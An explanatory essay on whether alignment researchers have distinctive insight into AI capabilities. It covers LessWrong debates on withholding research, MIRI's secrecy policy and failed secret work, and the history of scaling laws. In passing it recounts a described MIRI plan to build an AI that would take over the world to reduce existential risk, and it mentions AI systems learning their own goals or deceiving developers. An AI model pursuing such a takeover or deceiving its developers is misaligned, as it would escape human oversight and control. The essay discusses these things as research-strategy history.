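# Do alignment researchers have special insight into AI capabilities?

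## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

AI alignment is research that aims to make advanced artificial intelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. An alignment researcher is anyone doing research with that stated aim, whether at an AI company, a nonprofit or a university. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and the word also covers research that aims to make it do more. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* points out that people outside the alignment community call capabilities research "AI research". The two kinds of work overlap, because thinking about how to aim a powerful AI system soon requires thinking about how it would work. Some alignment researchers therefore worry that their ideas could speed up the development of the systems they fear. A few go further and believe that thinking about agency, goals and generalization gives them ideas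 for making AI more capable that mainstream machine-learning researchers lack.

That further claim surfaced in a May 2024 dispute on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024) asked people who study alignment to stop posting ideas about AI in public and to share them, if at all, only with trusted colleagues. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what goal-directed reasoners are, independent of any particular AI system. She argued that building an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) is harder than building one with any goals whatever, and that many more people, with much more money, are attempting the easier task. She therefore wanted researchers to ask before posting,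 "does this help alignment more than capabilities?", and thought the answer was almost never yes. She answered the objection that no private channel existed for such research by saying that people should keep their ideas to themselves.

Most of the commenters disagreed. One, who thought that publishing research on the inner workings of models probably did some good, said that every argument they knew of for silence by alignment researchers in particular depended on some quite specific assumption. The commenter gave three examples of such assumptions, without endorsing any of them. The first was that language models might be a dead end, so that making them more robust only gives better tools to whoever succeeds with a different approach. The second was that some group of alignment researchers might be on course to solve both alignment and capabilities, and then to stop everyone else. The third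 was that people who think about alignment might have "unusually strong insights about capabilities, relative to people who think mostly about capabilities".

### Three readings of the claim

The assumption about unusually strong insights is easily confused with a much weaker claim, that alignment work sometimes helps capabilities by accident. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may also make it a better product, whatever its inventors intended. Under Leake's post, one commenter cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences, as safety research that had helped capabilities a great deal. Another commenter doubted the example. Even if it holds, helping capabilities by accident doesn't require any special understanding of how to make AI more capable.

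Alignment researchers might also be just as good at capability insights as anyone else. A capability insight is an idea that, once used, makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to make capable. If so, the alignment community would produce such ideas roughly in proportion to its small numbers. Leake thought parity was enough for her purpose. When an objector doubted that safety researchers had better ideas than capability researchers at the top labs, she answered that safety researchers "only need to have reasonably good ideas/research, not unusually good".

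The strong reading is that alignment researchers have distinctive insights, meaning capability insights that come from thinking about alignment and that mainstream researchers would not soon have had. The question of special insight concerns only this reading, because accidents and parity are both possible even if alignment researchers know nothing about capabilities that other researchers don't.

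In its *2018 Update* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had published an agent-foundations agenda in 2014, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default": most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* reproduces an account, apparently from inside MIRI, of why its caution extended even to conversations with other alignment researchers. This is one of the clearest statements of the strong reading. According to the account, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of MIRI's leading figures, had "a mindset that's good for both capabilities and alignment", and if staff talked about their work, the mindset would spread through the alignment community, reach OpenAI, and speed up capabilities there. The account's writer no longer believed this,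 and concluded that MIRI did not have enough evidence for it and should have shared more.

This is one person's recollection, and other people at MIRI may have had other reasons. But it shows what someone who holds the strong reading has to believe: that the mindset helps with capabilities, that people can pass it on through conversation, that OpenAI doesn't already have it, and that it would make a difference once OpenAI did. Any of these could be false while the rest are true.

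Distinctive insight is one of several premises in the case for withholding alignment research. The case also depends on whether labs listen to outsiders, how much the published work helps alignment, and what alignment research loses when researchers stop talking to each other. Some of these premises could justify withholding research even if alignment researchers had no distinctive insight. The commenter who wrote the longest reply to Leake guessed that their largest disagreement was over whether current alignment work helps alignment at all, and added that people should indeed stop if it doesn't. Distinctive insight matters most to people who value that work highly. If alignment researchers have rare ideas about capabilities, a small field could hasten dangerous systems by more than its size suggests, and even papers that help alignment might then do more harm than good overall.

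### Whose insight, and insight into what

"Alignment researchers" covers people in very different positions. Agent foundations research, such as Leake's work and MIRI's 2014 agenda, relies mainly on concepts and mathematics, so any advantage its researchers have would have to lie there. Empirical safety researchers outside the labs, in universities and nonprofits, run experiments on actual models, usually with less computing power than a large company and without access to its unpublished work. Safety staff inside the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) can work with the newest systems and talk every day to the people who build them.

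The difference in access complicates the evidence. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* lists computing power, practical know-how and cutting-edge systems among the things alignment research would lose if researchers withdrew from the companies. If those things help with alignment research, they surely help with capability ideas too. A good idea from a safety team at OpenAI may come as much from the team's access to these resources as from its thinking about alignment, so it is poor evidence of what a theorist at a nonprofit knows.

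Insights also differ in kind. The most obvious kind is a new method, such as a training procedure or a way of prompting a model. A less obvious kind is a correct forecast, made before others know it, of what larger models will be able to do. Such a forecast doesn't explain how to build those models, but a company that trusts it can use it to decide where to invest. A third kind is the ability to tell which of the many ideas in circulation will work.

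On one view, this last kind of insight, a sense of direction, is the scarce one. Under Leake's post, a commenter called leogao argued that high-level ideas have little value in themselves, because there are so many that researchers learn to ignore any without strong experimental support or a respected colleague's endorsement. The commenter instead valued "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct". The mindset that MIRI wanted to contain, if it existed, was presumably of this kind. A sense of direction is also the hardest kind to check, because it shows only in a long record of bets, and people tend to remember the bets that succeeded.

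On LessWrong, an insight that its holder ought to keep quiet is called an exfohazard. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* defines the term as information that is harmless to the individual who knows it but dangerous once many people do, and its chief example is an AI capability insight. A commenter on *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* defines it more loosely as "information that should not be leaked", which would include any trade secret. The stricter definition is more useful, but people can still misapply it, because calling an idea an exfohazard means predicting what other people would do with it. That prediction can be silly, as in the example in *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* of a stranger on the street who insists that nobody must ever mention birds, because birds are an exfohazard.

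In the discussion of that post, one participant reasoned that if somebody confides a dangerous idea to you, and you are confident you would have found it yourself a week later, they can ask you to keep it secret for only a week. Perhaps anyone can rederive anything given enough time, so what matters is how long it would take. Similarly, whether a capability insight is distinctive depends on how long the whole mainstream field would have taken to find it.

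### Four tests

Any idea that someone puts forward as a distinctive insight has to face four questions:

1. Who had the idea first?
2. Did it come from thinking about alignment?
3. How soon would others have found it?
4. How much did it matter?

Being the first to propose an idea is weak evidence of special insight, as an invented example shows. Ana, a theorist at a nonprofit, studies how an agent can lose track of its goal during a long task. In March she writes on a forum that a language model would finish more long tasks if it rewrote its list of remaining steps each time it completed one. Nobody has proposed this before. In May engineers at a company publish the same method, with experiments that show a large gain. They have never seen Ana's post and were responding to customers' complaints about unfinished jobs. In June a university group arrives at the method independently.

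Ana was the first to have this important capability insight, and it came from thinking about alignment. But mainstream researchers would have had it by May without her, so her lead was two months. If the engineers had read and believed her post the day it appeared, it could have saved them at most two months, but in fact it saved them no time.

Finding out who had an idea first takes more than a search for the earliest paper. Companies keep much of their work private, so an outsider may be the first to publish an idea that a company already had. One participant in the 2024 dispute warned that people who neither work at a large lab nor keep up with the literature will naturally overestimate how new their ideas are, and that if they are too frightened of an idea to investigate it, they may never learn that it isn't new. An overly strict search gives alignment researchers too little credit,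 because for almost any method that works, someone proposed a rough version years earlier and persuaded nobody. If an alignment researcher took up such an idea and gave others their first good reason to believe it, the researcher deserves some of the credit.

The best evidence that an idea came from alignment thinking is a note or a stated motive from before the idea succeeded. Explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence because they are easy to produce. The participant who warned about overestimated novelty also observed that many deep learning techniques worked for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave, and that people supplied many of the "insights" after the fact. Two other explanations for alignment researchers' good ideas need ruling out. They may just be more able than the average machine-learning researcher, as the longest reply to Leake suggested (with the caveat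 that this is probably not true in comparison with staff at the leading labs). If so, counting good ideas per person would overstate the value of alignment thinking, because the count would partly reflect the ability of the people who took it up. Some safety-minded people have also worked on capabilities directly, and what they discovered there is evidence about them more than about the study of alignment.

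We can only estimate how soon others would have found an idea, because we can't observe what would have happened without the original discovery. Independent rediscovery is the best guide, especially if it came soon after the original. If nobody rediscovered the idea, it helps to know how many people were working on the problem and whether the necessary ingredients, such as large enough models, had only just become available. If they had, the idea may have been new because nobody could have used it a year earlier.

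Importance is easier to measure, at least for methods. If a new training procedure achieves the same performance with half the computing power, it is worth as much to the developer as doubling the hardware budget for that work. The importance of a forecast or a sense of direction can't be calculated this way, so the evidence has to come from what people did differently because of it.

In the longest reply to Leake, a commenter counted very few capability insights from alignment work, and possibly none. As the commenter recognised, this count is weaker evidence than it looks. The alignment community is small, so it would have few successes to show even if its members were as productive as anyone. The value of capability ideas may also be very unequal, with a handful accounting for most of the progress, so a long run without a major insight is compatible with a real chance of finding one. The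 commenter answered that anyone who relies on this possibility must still give a reason to think it plausible.

The people with the best examples of distinctive insight, if there are any, have the strongest reason not to share them. One participant in the thread remarked that listing the things that should have stayed unpublished would be missing the point. The longest reply proposed that a trusted third party might check such examples and vouch for them without revealing the details. Otherwise, outsiders are in the same position as a commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, who did not know what MIRI was keeping secret and so could not tell who was right about the secrecy. Looking only at ideas that everyone already uses avoids this problem, because hiding where those ideas came from protects nothing. But it leaves out any idea that an alignment researcher has kept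 secret and nobody else has found since, which would be the most distinctive kind.

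## Why might thinking about agency, goals and generalization produce capability ideas?

People who believe that alignment researchers have distinctive insights can rarely point to one in public, so they mostly argue from the kind of thinking that alignment requires. Leake made one such argument, and one of her critics mentioned another without endorsing it. Two more are implicit in how alignment researchers describe their work.

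### A field that tinkers

The critic was Lawrence Chan, who wrote the longest reply to Leake. He allowed that someone might think deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems) spends too little time thinking about how to improve its models and too much time tinkering. Alignment researchers could then have a disproportionate effect on capabilities just by thinking, even though they aim at something else. Written out, the argument runs:

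1. Mainstream researchers improve models mainly by trial and error, and seldom ask what makes an agent able to handle many kinds of task.
2. That question leads to valuable ideas which trial and error would take a long time to find.
3. Alignment researchers do ask it, because they can't aim an agent they don't understand.
4. So alignment researchers probably have capability ideas that the mainstream lacks.

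*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue about a project that Kwa and several other junior researchers worked on at MIRI from September 2022, illustrates how premise 3 works in practice. One of them, Jeremy Gillen, wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He began with an agent whose picture of the world was a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, because such an agent could sometimes replace part of the picture with a more detailed version without changing the goal. His colleague Peter Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix that, they found the agent would have to model its own future planning. A question about keeping a goal stable had led, in a few steps, to two things a capable agent needs. But planning to gather information is an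 old topic in mainstream AI, and Gillen said the exercise had helped him think more clearly without producing any insight new to other people.

Premise 1 has some support. Richard Ngo, whose retrospective on the alignment field is the subject of *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, complained that machine-learning theorists had picked problems because it was easy to prove things about them. He wrote that until recently, nearly all theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward) dealt with situations so simple that a table could list them all. DeepMind's mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can generalize about as widely as humans do, but most of the researchers Ngo met there when he joined in 2018 still considered that mission eccentric.

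Premise 2 is more controversial. In a debate about MIRI's attitude to experiments, one participant said MIRI thinks AGI is held back mainly by missing insight, since nobody knows how to build it, and less by hardware. Another disagreed because insights depend on hardware, since they come much more easily once you can try lots of things and see what happens.

Both sides have used the discovery of DNA's structure as an example. Kwa pointed out that many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to explain life from first principles. John von Neumann worked out that organisms must transmit hereditary information digitally so that they can correct errors, but he got no further, and researchers needed crystallography data to find the structure. A reader replied that Erwin Schrödinger had predicted some of the molecule's basic features in 1944 by pure reasoning. Schrödinger argued that it had to be stable,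 like a crystal, but without a repeating pattern, because a repeating pattern couldn't carry much information. The reader said the discoverers credited Schrödinger with guiding their search, and Kwa added a note to the dialogue recommending the reply.

In both accounts, the theory became useful when it reached people who had the data. An alignment theorist with a comparable idea about AI would need experiments to turn it into a working method, and the frontier labs are best equipped to run them. Another reason to doubt premise 2 is that trial and error has worked very well in AI. Ngo, who is sympathetic to theory, accepts that the field has come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Perhaps theory would have brought faster progress, but the lack of fundamental insight has evidently not been much of an obstacle so far.

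### Working ahead of the market

Companies mostly study systems they can sell soon, while alignment researchers worry about systems nobody has built and so start thinking about them before there is a commercial reason to. If careful reasoning can reveal some of what those systems will be like, alignment researchers will learn it years before anyone who waits for a commercial reason to study them, and some of what they learn may help in building them.

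According to the participant who described MIRI's view of AGI, MIRI expects a sufficiently capable AI to have a property if the property doesn't seem hard to implement and agents without it would be systematically worse at getting what they want. Anyone who accepts such an argument also has a design idea, because giving an agent the property would apparently make it more effective.

Ngo thought that alignment researchers had gained a lead in this way. One of his examples is the idea that a trained system may have its own goals, separate from its training objective. He considered this insight so important that people now find it hard to appreciate how new it was. Meanwhile, many machine learning academics refused to take AGI seriously. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, said that worrying about its risks was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

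A lead of this kind shrinks once companies have a commercial reason to think about the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete to build AGI, so their staff have a strong incentive to ask what more capable systems will need. Ngo's example is also mainly a warning about what might go wrong with a trained system, and developers could fully agree with it without knowing how to train a better one. MIRI accepted part of this objection in 2018, when it wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's results were less likely to influence capabilities research.

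### Learning from wrong goals

A system can do well in training and still have learned the wrong goal. MIRI illustrated this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. To explain a similar failure in a machine, a researcher has to work out what in the data, the reward or the network led the system to learn this goal instead of the intended one, which would have fitted the training just as well. A researcher who knew that could presumably design a better training signal. The resulting system would keep doing its task properly in unfamiliar situations, making it more capable in practice.

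One of Soares's analogies, which Kwa recalled as unhelpful, supports the same conclusion. Kwa's team had proposed training an AI to have a property that would help with alignment, and Soares thought the AI wouldn't learn it well. He said you could train Kwa to predict the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and Kwa still couldn't beat grandmasters. The analogy treats failing to learn a safety property and failing to learn a skill as the same sort of problem. If they are, solving it for alignment also solves it for capabilities.

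However, Soares has also argued that capabilities will probably generalize further than alignment, so that a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goals. Those goals wouldn't come from a lack of ability, and correcting them would make the system safer without making it more capable. The argument that thinking about goals produces capability ideas works best for failures in which the system both has the wrong goal and performs badly, which mainstream researchers have the most reason to study because their customers notice them.

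Theorists and mainstream researchers may mean different things when they say they are interested in generalization. In the debate about MIRI and experiments, one participant raised the question of whether larger models do better or worse on inputs unlike their training data. People in machine learning would have bet on either answer, and this participant had wrongly expected larger models to do worse. Someone arguing for MIRI's side replied that neither answer was clearly relevant to alignment, or even to AGI, except perhaps to how long it would take to reach AGI by making models bigger. But the answer would be very useful to a company deciding how large a model to train.

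### Leake's argument from rationality

Leake supposed that people who focus on alignment tend to be more rational, and so better at working out what they need to solve their problem. If that is true, alignment researchers are more likely than capabilities researchers to already have the ideas they need, and a published idea about AI will help capabilities researchers more. She stressed that she was only comparing the two groups, and wasn't claiming that alignment researchers had everything they needed.

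The argument is a reason for silence, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers know anything special about capabilities. To show that, it needs the further premise that people who reason this well would also outdo the mainstream at capabilities if they worked on them. Leake seems to have believed something like this. She wanted LessWrong to teach reasoning skills that could help people find out how to build a superintelligence, because she thought the same skills would more likely lead them to realize first that they shouldn't.

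Chan objected that her argument treats research as reasoning ability plus outside ideas and leaves out experiments, which make up most of capabilities work. He also suspected that alignment researchers need outside ideas more than capabilities researchers do, if only as a sanity check, because they have few other ways to tell when they are wrong.

The correlation between alignment and rationality is also doubtful. Wei Dai, who did some of the early work on decision theory in the same community, argued in 2026 that humans are really bad at strategy and philosophy, and cited MIRI as an example. Even if people who care about alignment are more capable than the average machine-learning researcher, Chan doubted that they are more capable than the staff of the leading labs, whom they would have to outperform.

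### Ideas that worked for the wrong reasons

All of these arguments assume that people who think better about AI will have better ideas for building it. The history of deep learning gives this assumption only limited support. The participant in the 2024 dispute who observed that inventors are often wrong about why their techniques work gave Adam and batch normalization as examples. Adam is an algorithm that adjusts the size of the training steps separately for each of a network's parameters (the numbers that change as it learns). Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch of training examples. Its inventors thought it helped by keeping each layer's inputs stable. Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation, but people kept using the method because it worked.

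The participant counted much of the work on Bayesian neural networks among the brilliant insights that turned out to be basically useless. An ordinary neural network has a single value for each parameter, whereas a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over the possible values, so in principle it can represent how uncertain it is. Many clever ways of building assumptions about the right answer into a network were even harmful in the long run.

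Awkwardly for Leake, the participant concluded that if alignment requires clear thinking and capabilities progress doesn't, then insights from clear thinking should help alignment more than capabilities.

These examples make it harder to believe that a deep understanding of agents is the usual route to a better model, but they are not decisive. According to the tinkering argument, hardly anyone in the field was thinking hard enough, so someone who accepts it could say that we should expect mistaken explanations. A mistaken explanation can also lead its inventor to a good method, as may have happened with batch normalization.

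Mainstream researchers can do without much understanding because they can test their ideas quickly. As Chan pointed out, they can make a change and see whether it lowers a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Small experiments can mislead, since a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one, but they rule out many bad ideas with little effort. No such test exists for a theory of how an AI might come to deceive its developers, so alignment theorists can be wrong for years without finding out. Their confidence about which direction to pursue therefore deserves less weight than that of people who discover their mistakes through experiments every week.

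Kwa's team at MIRI had this problem. For most of the project, they would take up a question, realize it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and drop it after a few days or months. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa says he felt they learned very little from abandoning these questions, and he complains of a "severe lack of feedback loops".

Alignment researchers who suspect that an idea would improve AI models could run the quick test themselves. But the test is capabilities research, as the participant in the 2024 dispute observed, and people who are afraid of an idea have the strongest reason not to try it. So they may go on fearing an idea that an afternoon of testing would have shown doesn't work.

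### What MIRI believed and what it found

MIRI has acted on the belief in special insight more visibly than any other institution, and its early plans went well beyond keeping ideas quiet. In a video that was online by 2011, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky said that his job was to figure out how to build a friendly AI and then build one. An earlier version of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* described a plan to build such an AI "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks" (threats to humanity's survival). The author changed the wording after a discussion with two people, including Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017.

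In his 2026 comments, Dai described MIRI's plan as building a friendly AI that would improve itself, using a small team with perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and, as far as he could find, hadn't clearly retracted it until much later. He also remembered hearing from Taylor, sometime after 2016, that MIRI had been looking for recruits to make a determined attempt at AGI. But he said that by 2016 the goal had become more modest, and MIRI was moving towards an AI that would carry out a limited task. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how far MIRI's strategy was to build the AI itself. Ngo also thought it crucial that the plan began with understanding agency, since a failure at that stage would do little damage.

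If Dai is roughly right, MIRI's leaders thought a small group might build AGI even though much larger organizations were also working on AI. This would have made sense only if they expected to understand something the others didn't. So the plan is good evidence that they believed in their own insight, but it doesn't show whether that belief was correct.

MIRI's explanation of its 2018 secrecy policy was more cautious. MIRI called its research "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense, and used two analogies for how success might affect capabilities. The first was interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores an upper and a lower bound for each number to show how large the error can be. This is a new way of doing arithmetic, but it will never make ordinary calculations faster. If insights about alignment are like this, MIRI should spread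 them as widely as possible. The second analogy was probability theory. It can't classify images by itself, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI found it plausible that a theory of alignable AI would start new capabilities research in the same way. It didn't claim to know which analogy was right, and thought this uncertainty was a reason to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

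Several of MIRI's reasons for secrecy had little to do with whether its insights were dangerous. Researchers at closed retreats said they could think more freely when they knew nothing would get out. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and Soares doubted they got much from it. MIRI also told its readers that the algorithms it was investigating wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. It expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including harder recruiting and fundraising and less feedback from researchers elsewhere. A research group with no capability insights could adopt the same policy for the same reasons, so the policy is weak evidence that MIRI had any.

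Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described how the secret research had gone. He had been most excited about an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the process of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. This project had "largely failed", he wrote, in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the theory was flawed. Part of the trouble was that they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left and others tried to rescue the work. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

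In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion said much the same about an ambitious research push that they dated to 2020 and 2021, which may or may not have been part of the same programme. The employee thought the push was the right bet but said it resulted in essentially nothing. They were much prouder of the agent-foundations team, and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly. MIRI published a good deal of that team's work.

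The failure of MIRI's secret research is weak evidence against the strong reading. MIRI was looking for a kind of AI that people could align, and had said in 2018 that it wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency. It could have failed at its own goal and still found ideas for making AI more capable. But if its researchers had an unusual understanding of how minds work, one might expect them to have found an alternative to gradient descent after about three years without pressure to publish, or at least to know why they hadn't.

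The belief in special insight persisted at MIRI and shaped the project that Kwa joined in 2022. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* reproduces Kwa's account of the "mindset". Soares mentored the team about one week in six. He withheld most of his detailed models, which he considered close to capability insights, and the team needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share. The project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking, so they often couldn't tell which of their own ideas came from his. They would have needed a long conversation to sort this out before sharing anything, and Kwa thought this strongly discouraged sharing.

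After a year Kwa was underwhelmed by what they had produced, and he reasoned that a stuck team probably had no very dangerous secrets. He also reported that Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, had pointed out to him that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for there to be many easy discoveries left. This bears directly on whether alignment researchers have special insight, but it is one researcher's judgement of an inexperienced team that hadn't seen most of Soares's models. Gillen was much happier with the project. He had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life and found the secrecy rules basically reasonable, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

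A reader of the dialogue called the belief in a dangerous mindset extraordinary and asked for evidence. Kwa answered that MIRI had invented logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and a new family of decision theories, and that many members of his team felt they had learned a lot. He gave what he called a very rough estimate of 2.5 to 7.5 percent for the chance that the mindset was useful and would also spread, lower than he would have said before. His examples are reasonable evidence that people at MIRI can be original, but much weaker evidence about capabilities, since MIRI had acknowledged in 2018 that machine-learning researchers weren't using its work on logical induction or decision theory.

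Soares then joined the discussion to correct the impression that he was sure of his insights. He wrote that he gave some probability to having ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked, because most ideas don't. So the rules were supposed to contain the mindset of someone who claimed only that he might have a capability insight. That could still be a reason for caution, but it doesn't give anyone else much reason to believe that the insight exists.

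### What a secret idea can prove

Outsiders learn very little from the silence of an organization that is silent about nearly everything. Suppose that you put the odds that MIRI has a major capability insight at 1 to 10. If it has one, you expect it to say nothing with probability 0.95. If it hasn't, you still expect it to say nothing with probability 0.90, because it keeps most of its results private anyway. By Bayes' rule, MIRI's silence multiplies your odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

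(1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.106

Your odds have hardly changed and are now about 1.06 to 10. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the two probabilities are close. Silence would be more informative from a group that usually published everything, since such a group would need a special reason to stay silent.

MIRI's report of failure is better evidence than its silence that it isn't hiding a discovery, because an institute that depends on donations would have preferred good news. People who had found something dangerous might also say they had failed, but if success, silence and failure all count as signs of a hidden discovery, no evidence could change a believer's mind.

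Secret ideas can become evidence later. If other people discover the same idea and it works, whoever kept it secret can produce a dated note, since by then there is little left to protect. They can prove the date if they published a cryptographic hash of the note when they wrote it. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the text but that practically no other text would match. The note would show who had the idea first and how much later others discovered it. A single successful note wouldn't prove much, though, if the same person had also written down hundreds of ideas that failed. Since most ideas don't work, we would need to see all of someone's notes before crediting them with special insight.

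The trusted third party that Chan proposed would be quicker. He also doubted that naming a few examples publicly would do as much harm as Leake might fear, because clear examples would probably persuade the community to publish far fewer insights.

The third party could fairly easily use dated notes to confirm that an idea came from thinking about alignment, and anyone who knew the literature could rule out ideas already in print. Testing whether an idea works would be harder, because that takes experiments, and the third party would end up doing the research that the owner wanted to prevent. Estimating how soon the mainstream would have had the idea would be harder still, since the frontier labs don't publish everything they know. Senior researchers at the labs could make the best estimate, but Kwa's team had kept quiet so that its ideas wouldn't reach people like them.

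## Did safety-minded researchers discover scaling laws?

Scaling laws are easier to assess than secret ideas because they are public and anyone can check their origins. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data and computing power (compute) used to train it. The best-known ones come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper that measured how language models improve as they grow. Four of the paper's ten authors (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) later co-founded Anthropic, which presents itself as a company built around AI safety.

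At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said he thought that he and the OpenAI colleagues who became his co-founders were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. If they were, and if thinking about alignment led them to recognize scaling laws, this would be a very strong example of distinctive insight.

### What the formula says

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of network behind today's leading language models. They found that with enough data and training, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

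L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

N leaves out the parameters that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The large constant depends on how the text is split into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent matters more, because it sets how much a bigger model helps. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by

10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

whether the original model was large or small. According to the formula, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion has a loss of about 2.38. In terms of probabilities, the larger model typically gives the right token about 9 percent instead of 6.

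This is a modest improvement for a model ten times the size, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters. But the improvement was predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050 if the developer divides it well between a larger model and more data. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and one with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore expect a better model from spending more, even without a new architecture.

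### Who found the pattern first

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had published much of this two years earlier in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of a dataset, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better architectures lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of word-prediction network had almost the same exponent, about 0.066.

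Their reasons were commercial and practical. They wanted to know how data and compute lead to better products, and they suggested that companies could use the curves to set accuracy targets and plan computing systems. They didn't claim to be the first to see a power law, and they cited earlier examples, including a 2001 language study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill whose results also appeared to follow one.

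Two years later, a mostly academic team led from MIT put model size and data into one formula. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, approximated the error as

error ≈ a ÷ n^α + b ÷ m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the size of the model and c is the error that would remain however much of either you added. They adjusted the formula for models so small that they are only guessing. To test it, they fitted it to small models and predicted the results of larger ones. In one test they used models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and up to an eighth of the data, and the predictions for an image task and a language task were off by less than 5 percent on average.

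The OpenAI paper came out four months after Rosenfeld's. Kaplan and colleagues cited both earlier papers and added that Rosenfeld's, which appeared after they had finished their own work, made similar predictions about model size and data. Kaplan's team ran much larger experiments, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Rosenfeld's language experiments started from networks of 20 to 41 million parameters and mostly shrank them. Kaplan's team also studied how the loss depends on compute more fully than either earlier team had.

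The formula for model size and data is therefore a poor example of distinctive insight. Baidu's researchers published the basic pattern first, and a university team independently arrived at a joint formula within months. There is no sign that either paper came from alignment thinking.

### The rule for spending compute, and its correction

What the OpenAI team added was advice about how to spend a budget. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into the model:

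N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

where C is compute and ∝ means "grows in proportion to". A developer who followed this rule would train a very large model on relatively little text, and stop long before it had finished learning.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate:

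N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

The two rules soon diverge as budgets grow:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their rule in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, compared models of different sizes on the same compute budget, and fitted a formula to all the results. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The fitted formula has the same form as Rosenfeld's before the adjustment for tiny models, with a term for model size, a term for data and a constant.

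Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan's result partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model. Partway through a long run, a model's loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run designed to stop there, so using these measurements biased their comparison of model size with data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

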